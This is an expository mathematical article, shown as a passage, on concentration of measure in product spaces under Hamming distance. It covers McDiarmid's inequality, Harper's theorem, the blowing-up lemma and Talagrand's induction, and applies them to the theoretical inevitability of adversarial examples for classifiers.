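# Concentration of Measure under Hamming Distance and Adversarial Examples

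## Hamming distance, independent inputs and adversarial examples

In probability theory, concentration of measure means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all of the space lies close to any set that holds a fair share of the probability. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, describes this for points made up of many independent parts, where most points are close to any set with probability at least one half. In machine learning, adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a program that normally classifies inputs correctly gets them wrong.

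In 2018 several groups of researchers proposed that concentration of measure could explain adversarial examples. Even a good program gets some inputs wrong. If those inputs have non-negligible total probability, concentration implies that almost every other input is close to one of them, however the program is designed. This section covers the version of the argument in which an input consists of independent parts and the distance between two inputs is the number of parts in which they differ.

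### Inputs and the distance between them

An input is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ), whose n entries are called coordinates. A coordinate might be a bit, an answer on a questionnaire or the brightness of a pixel. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, because each pixel has three values. Coordinates can also be much larger objects. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) treats a whole training set as a single input, with each labelled example as one coordinate.

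Inputs are drawn from a probability distribution. It is a product distribution if the coordinates are independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help you guess the others. The coordinates can have different distributions. For example, one can be the toss of a fair coin and the next the roll of a loaded die.

The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of coordinates in which they differ. The sequences 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth places, so their distance is 2. The distance doesn't depend on how large each difference is. Changing one pixel value from black to white gives a distance of 1, and so does shifting it by a single shade that nobody would notice. If a picture has 150,528 values, shifting every value by one shade gives a distance of 150,528, though the result looks the same.

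A change that is small in Hamming distance can look quite unlike the faint, evenly spread perturbations in most pictures of adversarial examples. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the contrast with a photograph of an ox. A perturbation spread over the whole image makes a network classify it as a traffic light, but leaves visible marks on the smooth sky. Changes restricted to a small subset of pixels disappear into the grass.

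### Errors and adversaries

A classifier is a function h that gives every input a label. The ground truth is another function, c, which gives every input its correct label. The inputs on which the two disagree make up the error region,

E = {x : h(x) ≠ c(x)},

and the probability that a random input falls in E, when nobody tampers with it, is the initial error ε. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has ε = 0.01.

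In the standard illustration of an adversarial example, described in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but gives a different answer for a second picture that a human eye cannot tell from the first. A precise definition needs a limit on the change. Suppose an adversary can alter at most b coordinates of x, where b is called the adversary's budget. An adversarial example for x is then an input x′ within Hamming distance b of x that the classifier gets wrong, so that h(x′) ≠ c(x′). *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares this definition with two others in the literature, one requiring that h(x′) differ from the predicted label h(x) and the other that it differ from the true label c(x). All three agree if the classifier is right about x and the change is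 too small to alter the correct answer.

The adversary can turn an input into an error exactly when the input is within distance b of the error region E. For any set A, the b-expansion A_b is the set of all inputs within distance b of some member of A. The adversarial risk is the probability of E_b, which is the chance that a random input has an adversarial example within the budget. With a budget of zero, it equals ε. We write δ for the share of inputs outside E_b, so the adversarial risk is 1 − δ.

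### Ten thousand coin flips

A sequence of 10,000 fair coin tosses is an input with n = 10,000 independent coordinates. The number of heads has mean 5,000 and standard deviation √n/2 = 50. About two sequences in three have between 4,950 and 5,050 heads, and about 1% have 4,884 or fewer.

Now suppose that a classifier has the job of spotting biased coins. It answers "biased" if it counts 4,884 heads or fewer and "fair" otherwise. Every sequence here comes from a fair coin, so the ground truth is "fair" throughout, and the classifier errs on exactly the 1% of sequences with the fewest heads. (A statistician would recognise a one-sided test at the 1% level.)

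A median sequence has 5,000 heads. If an adversary turns 116 of them into tails, which changes 1.2% of the coordinates, the classifier labels the sequence "biased". Two independently tossed sequences differ in about 5,000 places, so 116 is a very short Hamming distance. An adversary who can change up to 116 coordinates raises the error from 1% to about 50%, and one who can change up to 233 raises it to 99%, because 99% of all sequences have at most 5,117 heads.

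The numbers are small because the head count varies on the scale of √n while the sequence has length n. Diochnos and colleagues give the general formula for long sequences of fair coin flips: to raise the error from ε to a target t, the adversary needs a budget of about

b ≈ (√n / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(t) − Φ⁻¹(ε)),

where Φ⁻¹(t) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability t. From an error of 1%, this comes to just under 1.17√n flips for a target of 50% and just under 2.34√n for a target of 99%. As sequences get longer, the number of flips goes up and their share of the sequence goes down.

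| Coordinates | Standard deviation of heads | Flips from 1% error to 50% | Flips from 1% error to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 12 (12%) | 23 (23%) |
| 10,000 | 50 | 116 (1.2%) | 233 (2.3%) |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 1,163 (0.12%) | 2,326 (0.23%) |

Making a classifier more accurate does not move typical inputs much farther from an error. If the coin tester erred on only one sequence in a million, an adversary could still cause an error by changing just 238 flips in a median sequence of 10,000. This ten-thousandfold reduction in the error rate only roughly doubles the number of flips the adversary must change.

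An error region made of low head counts is the hardest kind for the adversary to reach. The sequences with the fewest heads are those nearest to the all-tails sequence, so they form a ball in Hamming distance, and a theorem that Lawrence Harper published in 1966 shows that such balls expand the least among all sets of a given size. Diochnos and colleagues use the theorem to extend the formula to every classifier whose inputs are fair coin flips. The budget in the formula is enough whatever the shape of the error region, and often far more than enough. For example, a classifier that errs whenever the first seven tosses all come up tails has an initial error of 1 in 128, a little under 1%, and every sequence is at most seven flips from an error.

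Some inputs are still far from the coin tester's error region. The sequence of 10,000 heads, for example, is 5,116 flips away from it. A random draw practically never produces such inputs.

The concentration function sums up how strongly a space behaves in this way, with no reference to any classifier. For a budget b it is

α(b) = sup {1 − Pr[A_b] : Pr[A] ≥ 1/2}.

α(b) is the largest probability that can remain outside a set A after A is expanded by b, where A can be any set with probability at least one half. For 10,000 coin flips, α(50) is about 16%, α(100) about 2.3% and α(150) about 0.13%. Talagrand describes the phenomenon this way: in many situations, α(b) becomes extremely small as b grows.

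### Where the argument comes from

Guédon and Prochno (2024), in *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*, trace concentration of measure to the isoperimetric inequality on the high-dimensional sphere. An isoperimetric inequality identifies which set of a given size grows least when expanded. On the sphere that set is a round cap, and a cap that covers half of a high-dimensional sphere needs only a thin extra band to take in nearly everything else. This result goes back to Paul Lévy. In *MM-Spaces and Group Actions*, Pestov lists the three publications that largely shaped the theory: Lévy's book, a paper by Mikhail Gromov and Vitali Milman, and Milman's new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem that high-dimensional convex bodies have nearly round cross-sections. Milman made concentration a subject in its own right during the 1970s and, according to the Norwegian Academy of Science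 and Letters (2024), coined the term. Talagrand credits a book by Milman and Gideon Schechtman with the basic result for products of independent parts under Hamming distance. Talagrand then developed much sharper inequalities for such products, work that the Academy singled out when it awarded him the Abel Prize in 2024.

Research on adversarial examples is more recent. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that an imperceptible change to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily, and they introduced the name "adversarial examples". Many of their altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different training data, which suggested that the problem was not specific to one network. Battista Biggio and colleagues demonstrated similar attacks in the same year. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in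 *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the problem to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their inputs. Others built defences, but these did not last. Shafahi and colleagues describe how new attacks broke a whole group of defences from a single 2018 conference. After a few years of attacks and failed defences, it was natural to ask whether a robust classifier was possible at all.

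Concentration of measure offered a way to study adversarial examples without examining classifiers one at a time. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They tested it on 20 million random points and found no errors. A directed search still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They also proved that any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of the sphere has errors near most points on the sphere.

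Similar theorems for other spaces followed within months. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth function produces the images from Gaussian random numbers. Shafahi and colleagues treated the sphere and the cube, and Diochnos and colleagues treated coin flips. Each proof uses an isoperimetric inequality specific to its space. Mahloujifar and colleagues pointed out that a bound on the concentration function is enough. Such bounds hold for every product distribution under Hamming distance, so the conclusion about classifiers does too, with a somewhat larger constant in front of √n. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared versions of the same images at increasing resolution to see whether real data fit the assumptions behind these theorems.

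### The claim and its conditions

Suppose that the n coordinates of a random input are independent and that a classifier has initial error ε. The claim is that all but a fraction δ of inputs have an adversarial example within Hamming distance c√n. The constant c depends only on ε and δ, not on how the classifier works, how it was trained or what the coordinates represent. The claim covers only the existence of these examples, not how hard they are to find.

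This result depends on independence. If someone tosses a single coin and copies the result 10,000 times, the input is either all heads or all tails, each with probability one half. A classifier that errs only on all tails has an initial error of 50%, but the all-heads input is 10,000 changes away from the only input it misclassifies.

The initial error also has to be non-negligible. A perfect classifier has no error region for an input to be near. This requirement is weak, as the one-in-a-million coin tester shows, but some imperfect classifiers don't meet it either. If a classifier of 10,000 coin flips errs only on the all-tails sequence, its initial error is 2 to the power of −10,000, and a typical sequence would need about 5,000 of its flips changed to reach that error.

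Finally, distance means the number of coordinates changed, regardless of how much each one changes. This matters for pixel values, though not for coin flips, which can change in only one way. The adversary may change only a few pixels but can set each of them to any value. The claim does not cover an adversary who can shift every pixel by at most one shade.

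## McDiarmid's inequality and the distance to a set

The coin tester can be analyzed exactly because the number of heads in n fair tosses follows a binomial distribution. Most inputs are harder to analyze. The coordinates might be answers to questions with different numbers of options, and the error region could have any shape. A bound that covers every product distribution and every error region can assume only that the coordinates are independent.

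McDiarmid's inequality, which Colin McDiarmid published in 1989, gives such a bound. It limits how far a function of many independent coordinates deviates from its mean when no single coordinate affects it much. The Hamming distance from an input to a fixed set is a function of this kind, so the inequality also limits how far most inputs can be from an error region.

### Bounded differences

Let f be a function that gives every input a number. It has bounded differences if each coordinate i has a constant cᵢ such that

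|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ cᵢ whenever x and x′ differ only in coordinate i.

The number of heads in a sequence of tosses has cᵢ = 1 for every i. If the coordinates are numbers and the i-th lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, their sum has cᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ. The function doesn't have to be a sum. Zhao's *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics* gives the example of drawing n numbers at random from 1 to n, with repeats allowed, and counting the numbers that never come up. Changing one draw changes this count by at most 1.

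Other functions are too sensitive to concentrate around their mean. Suppose f equals n when the number of heads is even and 0 when it is odd. Then turning over any one coin changes f by n, and f is always n/2 from its mean of n/2.

Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012), in *Concentration inequalities*, describe bounded differences as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how steeply a function can change. If changing only coordinate i changes f by at most cᵢ, then the values of f at two inputs differ by at most the sum of cᵢ over the coordinates where the inputs differ. When every cᵢ is 1, this sum is the Hamming distance.

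McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function f with bounded differences whose coordinates X₁, …, Xₙ are independent. If Ef is the mean of f, then for every t > 0,

Pr[f − Ef ≥ t] ≤ exp(−2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

The same bound holds for the probability that f falls short of its mean by t or more. Each coordinate can have its own distribution, and its values don't have to be numbers.

McDiarmid's inequality doesn't require knowing the mean either. Zhao illustrates this with a 1987 theorem of Eli Shamir and Joel Spencer about the number of colours needed to colour the points of a random network so that no two linked points match. They proved that this number stays within order √n of its mean, where n is the number of points, without finding the mean. This is useful for classifiers too, because nobody knows in advance the average distance from an input to an error.

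The method of proof is older than the inequality. Wassily Hoeffding proved the bound for sums of independent bounded variables in 1963 and remarked that the argument also covers martingales, a kind of random sequence explained below. Kazuoki Azuma stated a martingale version in 1967. According to Boucheron and colleagues, it took some time before anyone saw how useful the martingale method was for general functions of independent variables. Talagrand credits Bernard Maurey with discovering how general the method is. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory McDiarmid_Inequality* contains a computer-checked version of the proof.

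### The proof

Reveal the coordinates one at a time, and after each one work out the average of f over the coordinates that are still hidden. Call this average Zᵢ after i coordinates:

Zᵢ = E[f | X₁, …, Xᵢ].

Z₀ is the mean Ef because no coordinates have been revealed yet, and Zₙ is the actual value of f because all n of them are known.

If we toss a fair coin three times, we can let f be the number of tosses we would have to change to make all three the same. This is the Hamming distance to the set {HHH, TTT}. It is 0 for those two sequences and 1 for the other six, so its average, Z₀, is 0.75. The first toss leaves the average at 0.75 whichever way it lands. The second toss lowers it to 0.5 if the two results agree and raises it to 1 if they don't. The third toss moves an average of 0.5 to 0 or 1 and leaves an average of 1 unchanged.

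The sequence Z₀, …, Zₙ is called the Doob martingale of f. In a martingale, the expected next value, given what is known so far, equals the present value. This holds here because Zᵢ₋₁ already averages over the possible values of coordinate i. The steps Dᵢ = Zᵢ − Zᵢ₋₁ therefore have mean zero given the earlier coordinates, and they add up to f − Ef.

The next task is to show that no step can vary much. In a two-page proof, Hsu (2024), in *McDiarmid's Inequality*, isolates the point where independence matters. Fix the coordinates x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ that are already visible and compare two possible values, u and v, for coordinate i. Because the coordinates are independent, the hidden ones have the same distribution in both cases. Both averages can therefore use the same random draw of the hidden coordinates, and the difference between the two values of Zᵢ is

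E[f(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, v, Xᵢ₊₁, …, Xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, u, Xᵢ₊₁, …, Xₙ)].

The two inputs in the brackets differ only in coordinate i. The function's values at these inputs therefore differ by at most cᵢ for every draw, and the average difference is also at most cᵢ. Given the earlier coordinates, all possible values of Zᵢ lie in an interval of length at most cᵢ, whose position can depend on those coordinates.

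This step fails without independence. In the earlier example, where someone copies the result of a single coin 10,000 times, changing one copy still changes the number of heads by only 1, so cᵢ = 1. But the first copy reveals all the others, so the expected number of heads jumps from 5,000 to either 0 or 10,000. The rest of the proof doesn't use independence and still works if the first step has a range of 10,000 instead of 1. It then bounds the chance that the count exceeds its mean by 5,000 at 61%. This bound is correct, since the true chance is 50%, but it shows no concentration. Theorems for dependent coordinates must keep these ranges small some other way.

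Knowing the range of each step, we can bound their sum with Hoeffding's lemma. If a random variable Y has mean zero and lies in an interval of length ℓ, then for every number s,

E exp(sY) ≤ exp(s²ℓ²/8).

To prove the lemma, suppose the interval runs from −pℓ to (1 − p)ℓ. The exponential curve bends upwards, so between the two ends of the interval it lies below the straight line that joins them. Replacing the curve with this line can only increase the average. The average height of the line depends only on the mean of Y, which is zero. The worst case is therefore a variable that takes only the two end values, with probability p for the upper one. For that variable,

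ln E exp(sY) = −psℓ + ln(1 − p + p·exp(sℓ)).

As a function of sℓ, the right-hand side has value zero and slope zero at sℓ = 0. Its second derivative has the form q(1 − q) for some q between 0 and 1, which is never more than 1/4. The function is therefore at most (sℓ)²/8, as the lemma requires.

Exponentials are useful here because they turn the sum of the steps into a product:

exp(s(f − Ef)) = exp(sD₁) · exp(sD₂) · … · exp(sDₙ).

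Given the first n − 1 coordinates, the last factor has an average of at most exp(s²cₙ²/8). Replace it with that constant, then do the same with the factor before it, and continue back to the first. If V is the sum c₁² + … + cₙ², the result is

E exp(s(f − Ef)) ≤ exp(s²V/8).

Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability. A positive quantity reaches a level L with probability at most its mean divided by L. For s > 0, f − Ef is at least t exactly when exp(s(f − Ef)) is at least exp(st), so

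Pr[f − Ef ≥ t] ≤ exp(s²V/8 − st).

This bound holds for every positive s and is smallest at s = 4t/V, where the exponent is 2t²/V − 4t²/V = −2t²/V. This completes the proof. Applying the result to −f gives the bound for values below the mean.

Many textbooks stop at a weaker version, Azuma's inequality, which assumes only that each step moves the average up or down by at most cᵢ. This allows a range of 2cᵢ, which makes the exponent four times smaller. The factor doesn't affect the order of magnitude in n, and Zhao tells students that they really shouldn't care about it, but it matters a lot for actual numbers. With 10,000 coordinates and every cᵢ equal to 1, McDiarmid's inequality bounds the chance of exceeding the mean by 200 at 0.03%, while Azuma's version bounds it at only 13.5%.

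### Numbers for 10,000 coordinates

When every cᵢ is 1, McDiarmid's bound is exp(−2t²/n). For n = 10,000, it is about 1.1% at t = 150 and 0.03% at t = 200. In Zhao's example of random draws, about 3,679 of the 10,000 numbers are never drawn, on average. The chance that 3,829 or more are never drawn is therefore at most 1.1%.

A simpler approach is to bound the variance. The Efron–Stein inequality, which also requires independent coordinates, is

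Var f ≤ E Var₁ f + … + E Varₙ f,

where Varᵢ f is the variance of f when only coordinate i is random and the others stay fixed. With bounded differences, f then stays in an interval of length cᵢ, and a variable in such an interval has variance at most cᵢ²/4. If every cᵢ is 1, the total is at most n/4. For 10,000 coordinates this means a variance of at most 2,500 and a standard deviation of at most 50, which are exactly the values for the number of heads. The Doob martingale leads to the same limit, because its steps are uncorrelated and their variances add up.

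The variance bound explains why fluctuations are of order √n, but it is much weaker for rare events. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation of at least t by the variance divided by t², which gives n/(4t²).

| Deviation t above the mean | Variance bound | McDiarmid's bound | Actual probability for the number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 61% | 16% |
| 100 | 25% | 13.5% | 2.3% |
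| 150 | 11% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| 200 | 6.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

The variance bound on the probability falls to 1% at a deviation of 500, compared with 152 for McDiarmid's bound. It falls to one in a million at a deviation of 50,000, which is five times the number of coordinates, compared with 263 for McDiarmid's.

### From functions to sets

Let A be any set of inputs with probability ε, and let f(x) be the Hamming distance from x to A, which is the smallest number of coordinates you have to change to turn x into a member of A. If you change one coordinate of x, its distance to each member of A changes by at most 1, so f also changes by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies with every cᵢ equal to 1, for every choice of A.

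The distance is 0 on A itself, and this limits its mean. Suppose that in 10,000 coordinates the mean distance to A were 300. Then a random input that landed in A would fall 300 below the mean, and by McDiarmid's inequality the chance of that is less than two in a hundred million. If A has probability 1%, the mean can't be that large. In general, if m is the mean distance, then

ε = Pr[f = 0] = Pr[f − m ≤ −m] ≤ exp(−2m²/n),

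and solving for m gives

m ≤ √(n ln(1/ε) / 2).

For n = 10,000 and ε = 1%, the average input is at most 152 changes from A.

The inequality also limits how many inputs are much farther away than average. The distance exceeds its mean by √(n ln(1/δ)/2) or more with probability at most δ. Adding the two amounts shows that all but a fraction δ of inputs are within

b = √(n/2) · (√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/δ))

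of A. If ε and δ are both 1%, b is about 304 for 10,000 coordinates, or 3% of the input. For a million coordinates it is about 3,035, or 0.3%. Zhao uses this argument for uniform bits, and it works for any product distribution without modification.

Both steps could use the variance bound instead, but the resulting distances would be much larger. For ε = δ = 1%, the distance would be 1,000 coordinates rather than 304. For a set with probability one in a million, the bound on the mean distance would be 50,000, which is useless because it exceeds the total number of coordinates. With McDiarmid's inequality, the bound for a set of probability p grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 1/p, so even sets with very small probability are close to most inputs.

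Taking ε = 1/2 gives a bound on the concentration function of every product distribution. When b is larger than √(n ln 2/2),

α(b) ≤ exp(−(2/n) · (b − √(n ln 2/2))²).

For 10,000 coordinates, this bound is about 19% at b = 150 and 1.9% at b = 200. The true values for fair coins are roughly 0.13% and 0.003%. Talagrand proves a bound of the same form by induction on the number of coordinates, without martingales.

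A bound for sets also gives a bound for functions. Let f be a function with every cᵢ equal to 1, and let M be its median. The set of inputs with f ≤ M has probability at least one half. Any input within distance b of this set has f ≤ M + b, so f exceeds M + b with probability at most α(b). Zhao proves that concentration of functions around the median is equivalent to expansion of sets in this sense.

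### Marton's proof and the blowing-up lemma

Marton (1996), in *Bounding d-Distance by Informational Divergence*, reaches the same expansion bound by comparing two random inputs directly. X is drawn from the whole distribution, and Y from the same distribution restricted to A. Marton builds them together, one coordinate at a time, so that they agree as often as possible. The expected number of coordinates in which they differ is at most √(n ln(1/ε)/2). Since Y belongs to A, X is on average at most that far from A, which is the earlier bound on the mean distance.

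In this proof, ln(1/ε) is the informational divergence between the whole distribution and its restriction to A. Informational divergence measures how different two probability distributions are.

Marton also gives a symmetric version. If two sets have probabilities ε and δ, the distance between their nearest members is at most b, where b has the same formula as before. With 10,000 independent coordinates, the nearest members of two sets of probability 1% each differ in at most 303 coordinates.

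Information theorists had been using a result of this kind since the 1970s. Ahlswede, Gács and Körner (1976), in *Bounds on Conditional Probabilities with Applications in Multi-User Communication*, used one to show that tolerating more decoding errors doesn't raise the rate at which information can be sent over a noisy channel. Each message has a set of received sequences that the receiver decodes as that message. They expanded each set by a Hamming distance that grows faster than √n but slower than n. The received sequence is then almost always in the right set, and the sets remain small enough for the rest of the argument.

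Their result became known as the blowing-up lemma. In the notation used here, they proved that

Pr[A_b] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + a(b − 1)/√n),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. They started from a theorem by Grigory Margulis about the boundary of a set and applied it once for each unit of expansion. Their bound has the right dependence on √n, but it requires each coordinate to have finitely many possible values. The constant a also depends on the smallest non-zero probability of any value and shrinks towards zero as that probability does. If a coordinate is a finely graded measurement or a whole training example, some values are extremely unlikely and the bound is of little use. McDiarmid's inequality has no such constant.

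The lemma often appears in a weaker form that covers much smaller sets. If the probability of A is not exponentially small in n, almost every input can be moved into A by changing a vanishing share of its coordinates. This form doesn't specify that the number of changes is of order √n. Marton (1986), in *A simple proof of the blowing-up lemma*, extended the lemma to continuous values, and Marton's 1996 paper calls concentration of measure a sharper form of the same property.

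For example, if inputs have a million independent coordinates and a set has probability exp(−200), or about 1 in 10⁸⁷, the expansion bound implies that the mean distance to the set is at most 10,000. It also implies that 99% of inputs are within about 11,500 coordinate changes of the set, or 1.2% of their coordinates.

### Harper's theorem and the exact answer for fair coins

For fair coin flips, we can find out how much the general bound overestimates. By Harper's theorem, Hamming balls expand least among sets of the same size, whatever the budget b. For sizes between those of two balls, Zhao describes a set that expands least. It consists of as many sequences as needed from the start of a list ordered by number of heads, with ties broken lexicographically.

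Frankl and Füredi (1981), in *A Short Proof for a Theorem of Harper About Hamming-Spheres*, prove the theorem by moving two sets apart. Start with sets A and B whose nearest members are some distance d apart. The aim is to turn A into a ball around the all-heads sequence and B into a ball around the all-tails sequence, without changing the size of either set or bringing them closer together. (A ball here may have an incomplete outermost layer.)

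If A isn't yet such a ball, it lacks some sequence that has more heads than one of its members. The same is true of B with tails in place of heads. Frankl and Füredi choose the member of A and the missing sequence that differ in the fewest places. To turn this member into the missing sequence, they change heads to tails in a set of positions U and tails to heads in a larger set V. They make the same exchange in every member of A that allows it, unless the result is already in A, and at the same time make the reverse exchange in B.

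No two members of a set become the same sequence, so both sets keep their size. Frankl and Füredi check each case to show that the distance between the sets doesn't fall below d. The check relies on choosing a pair with the fewest differences. Every round adds heads to A or tails to B, or both, so the process has to stop, which can happen only when both sets are balls.

Harper's theorem follows by taking B to be every sequence outside A_b. The proof replaces A and B with two balls of the same sizes that are still more than b apart. The b-expansion of the first ball therefore leaves out at least as many sequences as A_b does, so no set expands less than a ball of the same size.

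The coin tester's error region is a Hamming ball. Changing at most 116 outcomes moves half of all sequences into it, and changing at most 233 moves 99%. For fair coins, no error region of the same size requires more changes. McDiarmid's inequality gives upper bounds of 211 and 304.

In both the general bound and the normal approximation for coins, the budget is the sum of one amount that depends on ε, the probability of the set, and another that depends on δ, the share of inputs left out of reach. The table shows these amounts for 10,000 coordinates.

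| Probability ε or δ | Amount in the general bound | Amount for fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 | 0 |
| 10% | 107 | 64 |
| 1% | 152 | 116 |
| 0.1% | 186 | 155 |
| One in a million | 263 | 238 |

The general bound is least accurate for large sets. For a set of probability one half, the bound is 59 changes, but no changes are needed with fair coins. For a set of probability one in a million, the bound is about 11% too high, and the relative gap shrinks further as the probability falls.

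No bound that covers all product distributions can grow more slowly than √n. Fair coin flips are a product distribution, and expanding the coin tester's error region from 1% to 99% takes about 2.33√n changed flips, compared with 3.03√n in the general bound. A better proof could lower the constant from 3.03, but not below 2.33.

Some distributions can be much more concentrated than the worst case. Suppose each of 10,000 coins lands heads 1% of the time, so the number of heads has mean 100 and standard deviation about 10. If a classifier errs on the 1% of sequences with the fewest heads, changing about 23 coins in a median input is enough to cause an error. McDiarmid's inequality does not capture this because it uses only the largest effect each coordinate can have, and a coin that rarely lands heads can change the count by as much as a fair one.

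## Talagrand's inequalities and unequal costs of change

Talagrand proves the expansion bound by induction on the number of coordinates. The proof adapts to biased coins and to coordinates that are harder to change than others. The same method proves a much stronger theorem, in which the difficulty of changing a coordinate can depend on the input.

For Hamming distance, the result is as follows. Let A be any set of inputs, P(A) its probability under a product distribution on n coordinates, and d(x, A) the Hamming distance from x to A. Then for every k,

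Pr[d(X, A) ≥ k] ≤ exp(−k²/n) / P(A).

### The induction

Like McDiarmid's proof, this one bounds the average of an exponential. The claim is that for every t > 0,

E exp(t·d(X, A)) ≤ a(t)ⁿ / P(A), where a(t) = 1/2 + (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/4.

Suppose the claim holds for n coordinates, and let A be a set of inputs with n + 1. Take an input (x, ω), where x stands for the first n coordinates and ω for the last. An adversary who wants to reach A can leave ω alone. In that case x has to reach the slice A(ω), which contains every x′ for which (x′, ω) is in A. Alternatively, the adversary can spend one change on the last coordinate and give it whatever value is most convenient. Then x only has to reach the projection B, which is the union of all the slices. Therefore

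d((x, ω), A) ≤ min{d(x, A(ω)), 1 + d(x, B)}.

For example, let A be {HHH, TTT}. If the last toss is heads, the slice is {HH} and the projection is {HH, TT}. From HTH, it is best to keep the last toss and change the second. From TTH, keeping the last toss would mean changing both of the others, so it is better to change only the last.

Now fix ω and average over x. Because the coordinates are independent, x has the same distribution whatever ω is, and the claim for n coordinates applies to both the slice and the projection. The average of exp(t·d) is therefore at most

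a(t)ⁿ · min{1/P(A(ω)), eᵗ/P(B)} = (a(t)ⁿ/P(B)) · min{1/g(ω), eᵗ},

where g(ω) = P(A(ω))/P(B) lies between 0 and 1. It remains to average over ω, which takes a lemma about a single coordinate. For every function g with values between 0 and 1,

E min{1/g, eᵗ} · E g ≤ a(t).

The mean of g is P(A)/P(B), so the lemma turns the bound into a(t)ⁿ⁺¹/P(A), as the claim requires.

To prove the lemma, first raise g to e⁻ᵗ wherever it is smaller. This leaves the first average unchanged and can only increase the second. The curve 1/g bends upwards, so for a given mean of g, the average of 1/g is largest when g takes only the two extreme values, e⁻ᵗ and 1. If it takes the value e⁻ᵗ with probability u, the product of the averages is

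(1 − u + u·eᵗ)(1 − u + u·e⁻ᵗ) = 1 + u(1 − u)(eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ − 2).

This is largest at u = 1/2, where it equals a(t). The lemma also gives the base case of the induction, because with one coordinate, min{1/g, eᵗ} equals exp(t·d) if g is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere.

Finally, a(t) = cosh²(t/2) ≤ exp(t²/4). Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of a distance of k or more by exp(nt²/4 − tk)/P(A), and setting t = 2k/n gives the result.

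### Comparison with the martingale bound

If A has probability ε, the inequality places all but a fraction δ of inputs within

b = √(n · (ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)))

of A. McDiarmid's inequality gave √(n/2) · (√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/δ)). The two agree when ε = δ, and otherwise the martingale bound is smaller. The table shows both for 10,000 coordinates, rounded up.

| Probability ε of the set | Share δ left out | Induction | Martingale |
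|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 304 | 304 |
| 1% | 50% | 231 | 211 |
| One in a million | 1% | 430 | 415 |
| One in a million | 50% | 381 | 322 |

The induction bound is never more than √2 times the martingale bound. Talagrand closes the gap by running the same induction with P(A) raised to a power α in the denominator. The tail bound becomes

Pr[d(X, A) ≥ k] ≤ P(A)^(−α) · exp(−(2k²/n) · α/(α + 1)).

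With α = 1 this is the original inequality. A larger α gives a faster decay in k but a larger factor in front. The best α for each k gives

Pr[d(X, A) ≥ k] ≤ exp(−(2/n) · (k − √(n ln(1/P(A))/2))²)

whenever k is at least the square root that it subtracts. This is exactly the martingale bound.

Talagrand asked whether, for sets with probability at least one half, a bound of the form K·exp(−2k²/n) holds with the same constant K for all product distributions. It holds for fair coins by Harper's theorem, and fair coins are intuitively the worst case.

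### Fixed costs

Some coordinates are harder to change than others. Suppose changing coordinate i costs aᵢ, and measure the distance to A by the cheapest set of changes that leads there. The induction works as before, except that the step for coordinate i now contributes a factor of at most exp(t²aᵢ²/4). The result is

Pr[cost of reaching A ≥ u] ≤ exp(−u² / (a₁² + … + aₙ²)) / P(A).

If all 10,000 coordinates cost 1 to change, 99% of inputs can reach a set A of probability 1% at a cost of at most 304. If a defender makes 100 of the coordinates ten times as costly, the sum of squared costs rises from 10,000 to 19,900 and the bound rises to about 428. Raising the cost of a single coordinate to 100 instead would have nearly the same effect. When one coordinate costs far more than all the rest, the bound is weak, but no general bound could do much better, because membership of A might depend on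 that coordinate alone, and every input outside A would then have to change it to get in.

The cost can also depend on the old and new values of the coordinate. Let M be the largest possible cost of one change and s² the mean squared cost of turning one random value of a coordinate into another, independent one. If all coordinates have the same distribution, Talagrand proves that

Pr[cost of reaching A ≥ u] ≤ exp(−min{u²/(8ns²), u/(2M)}) / P(A).

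This covers pixels whose cost is the size of the shift in brightness, but the constant 8 makes the bound loose. For 10,000 brightness values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, s² is 1/6, and the bound for ε = δ = 1% is about 350. The Hamming bound of 304 also applies, since no change costs more than 1, so accounting for the size of each change gives no improvement here. It helps when high-cost changes are rare, as they are with heavily biased bits.

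### Biased bits

If each of 10,000 coordinates is 1 with probability p = 1% and 0 otherwise, two independent inputs differ in only 198 coordinates on average. The general bound of 304 is useless here, because an adversary could change fewer coordinates by replacing the whole input with a random member of the set.

Talagrand adapts the induction to this case, using the fact that a coordinate with only two values leaves less room in the one-coordinate lemma. The leading term is the sharpened inequality with n replaced by 4p(1 − p)n:

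Pr[d(X, A) ≥ k] ≤ exp(−(k − √(2p(1 − p)n ln(1/P(A))))² / (2p(1 − p)n) + R).

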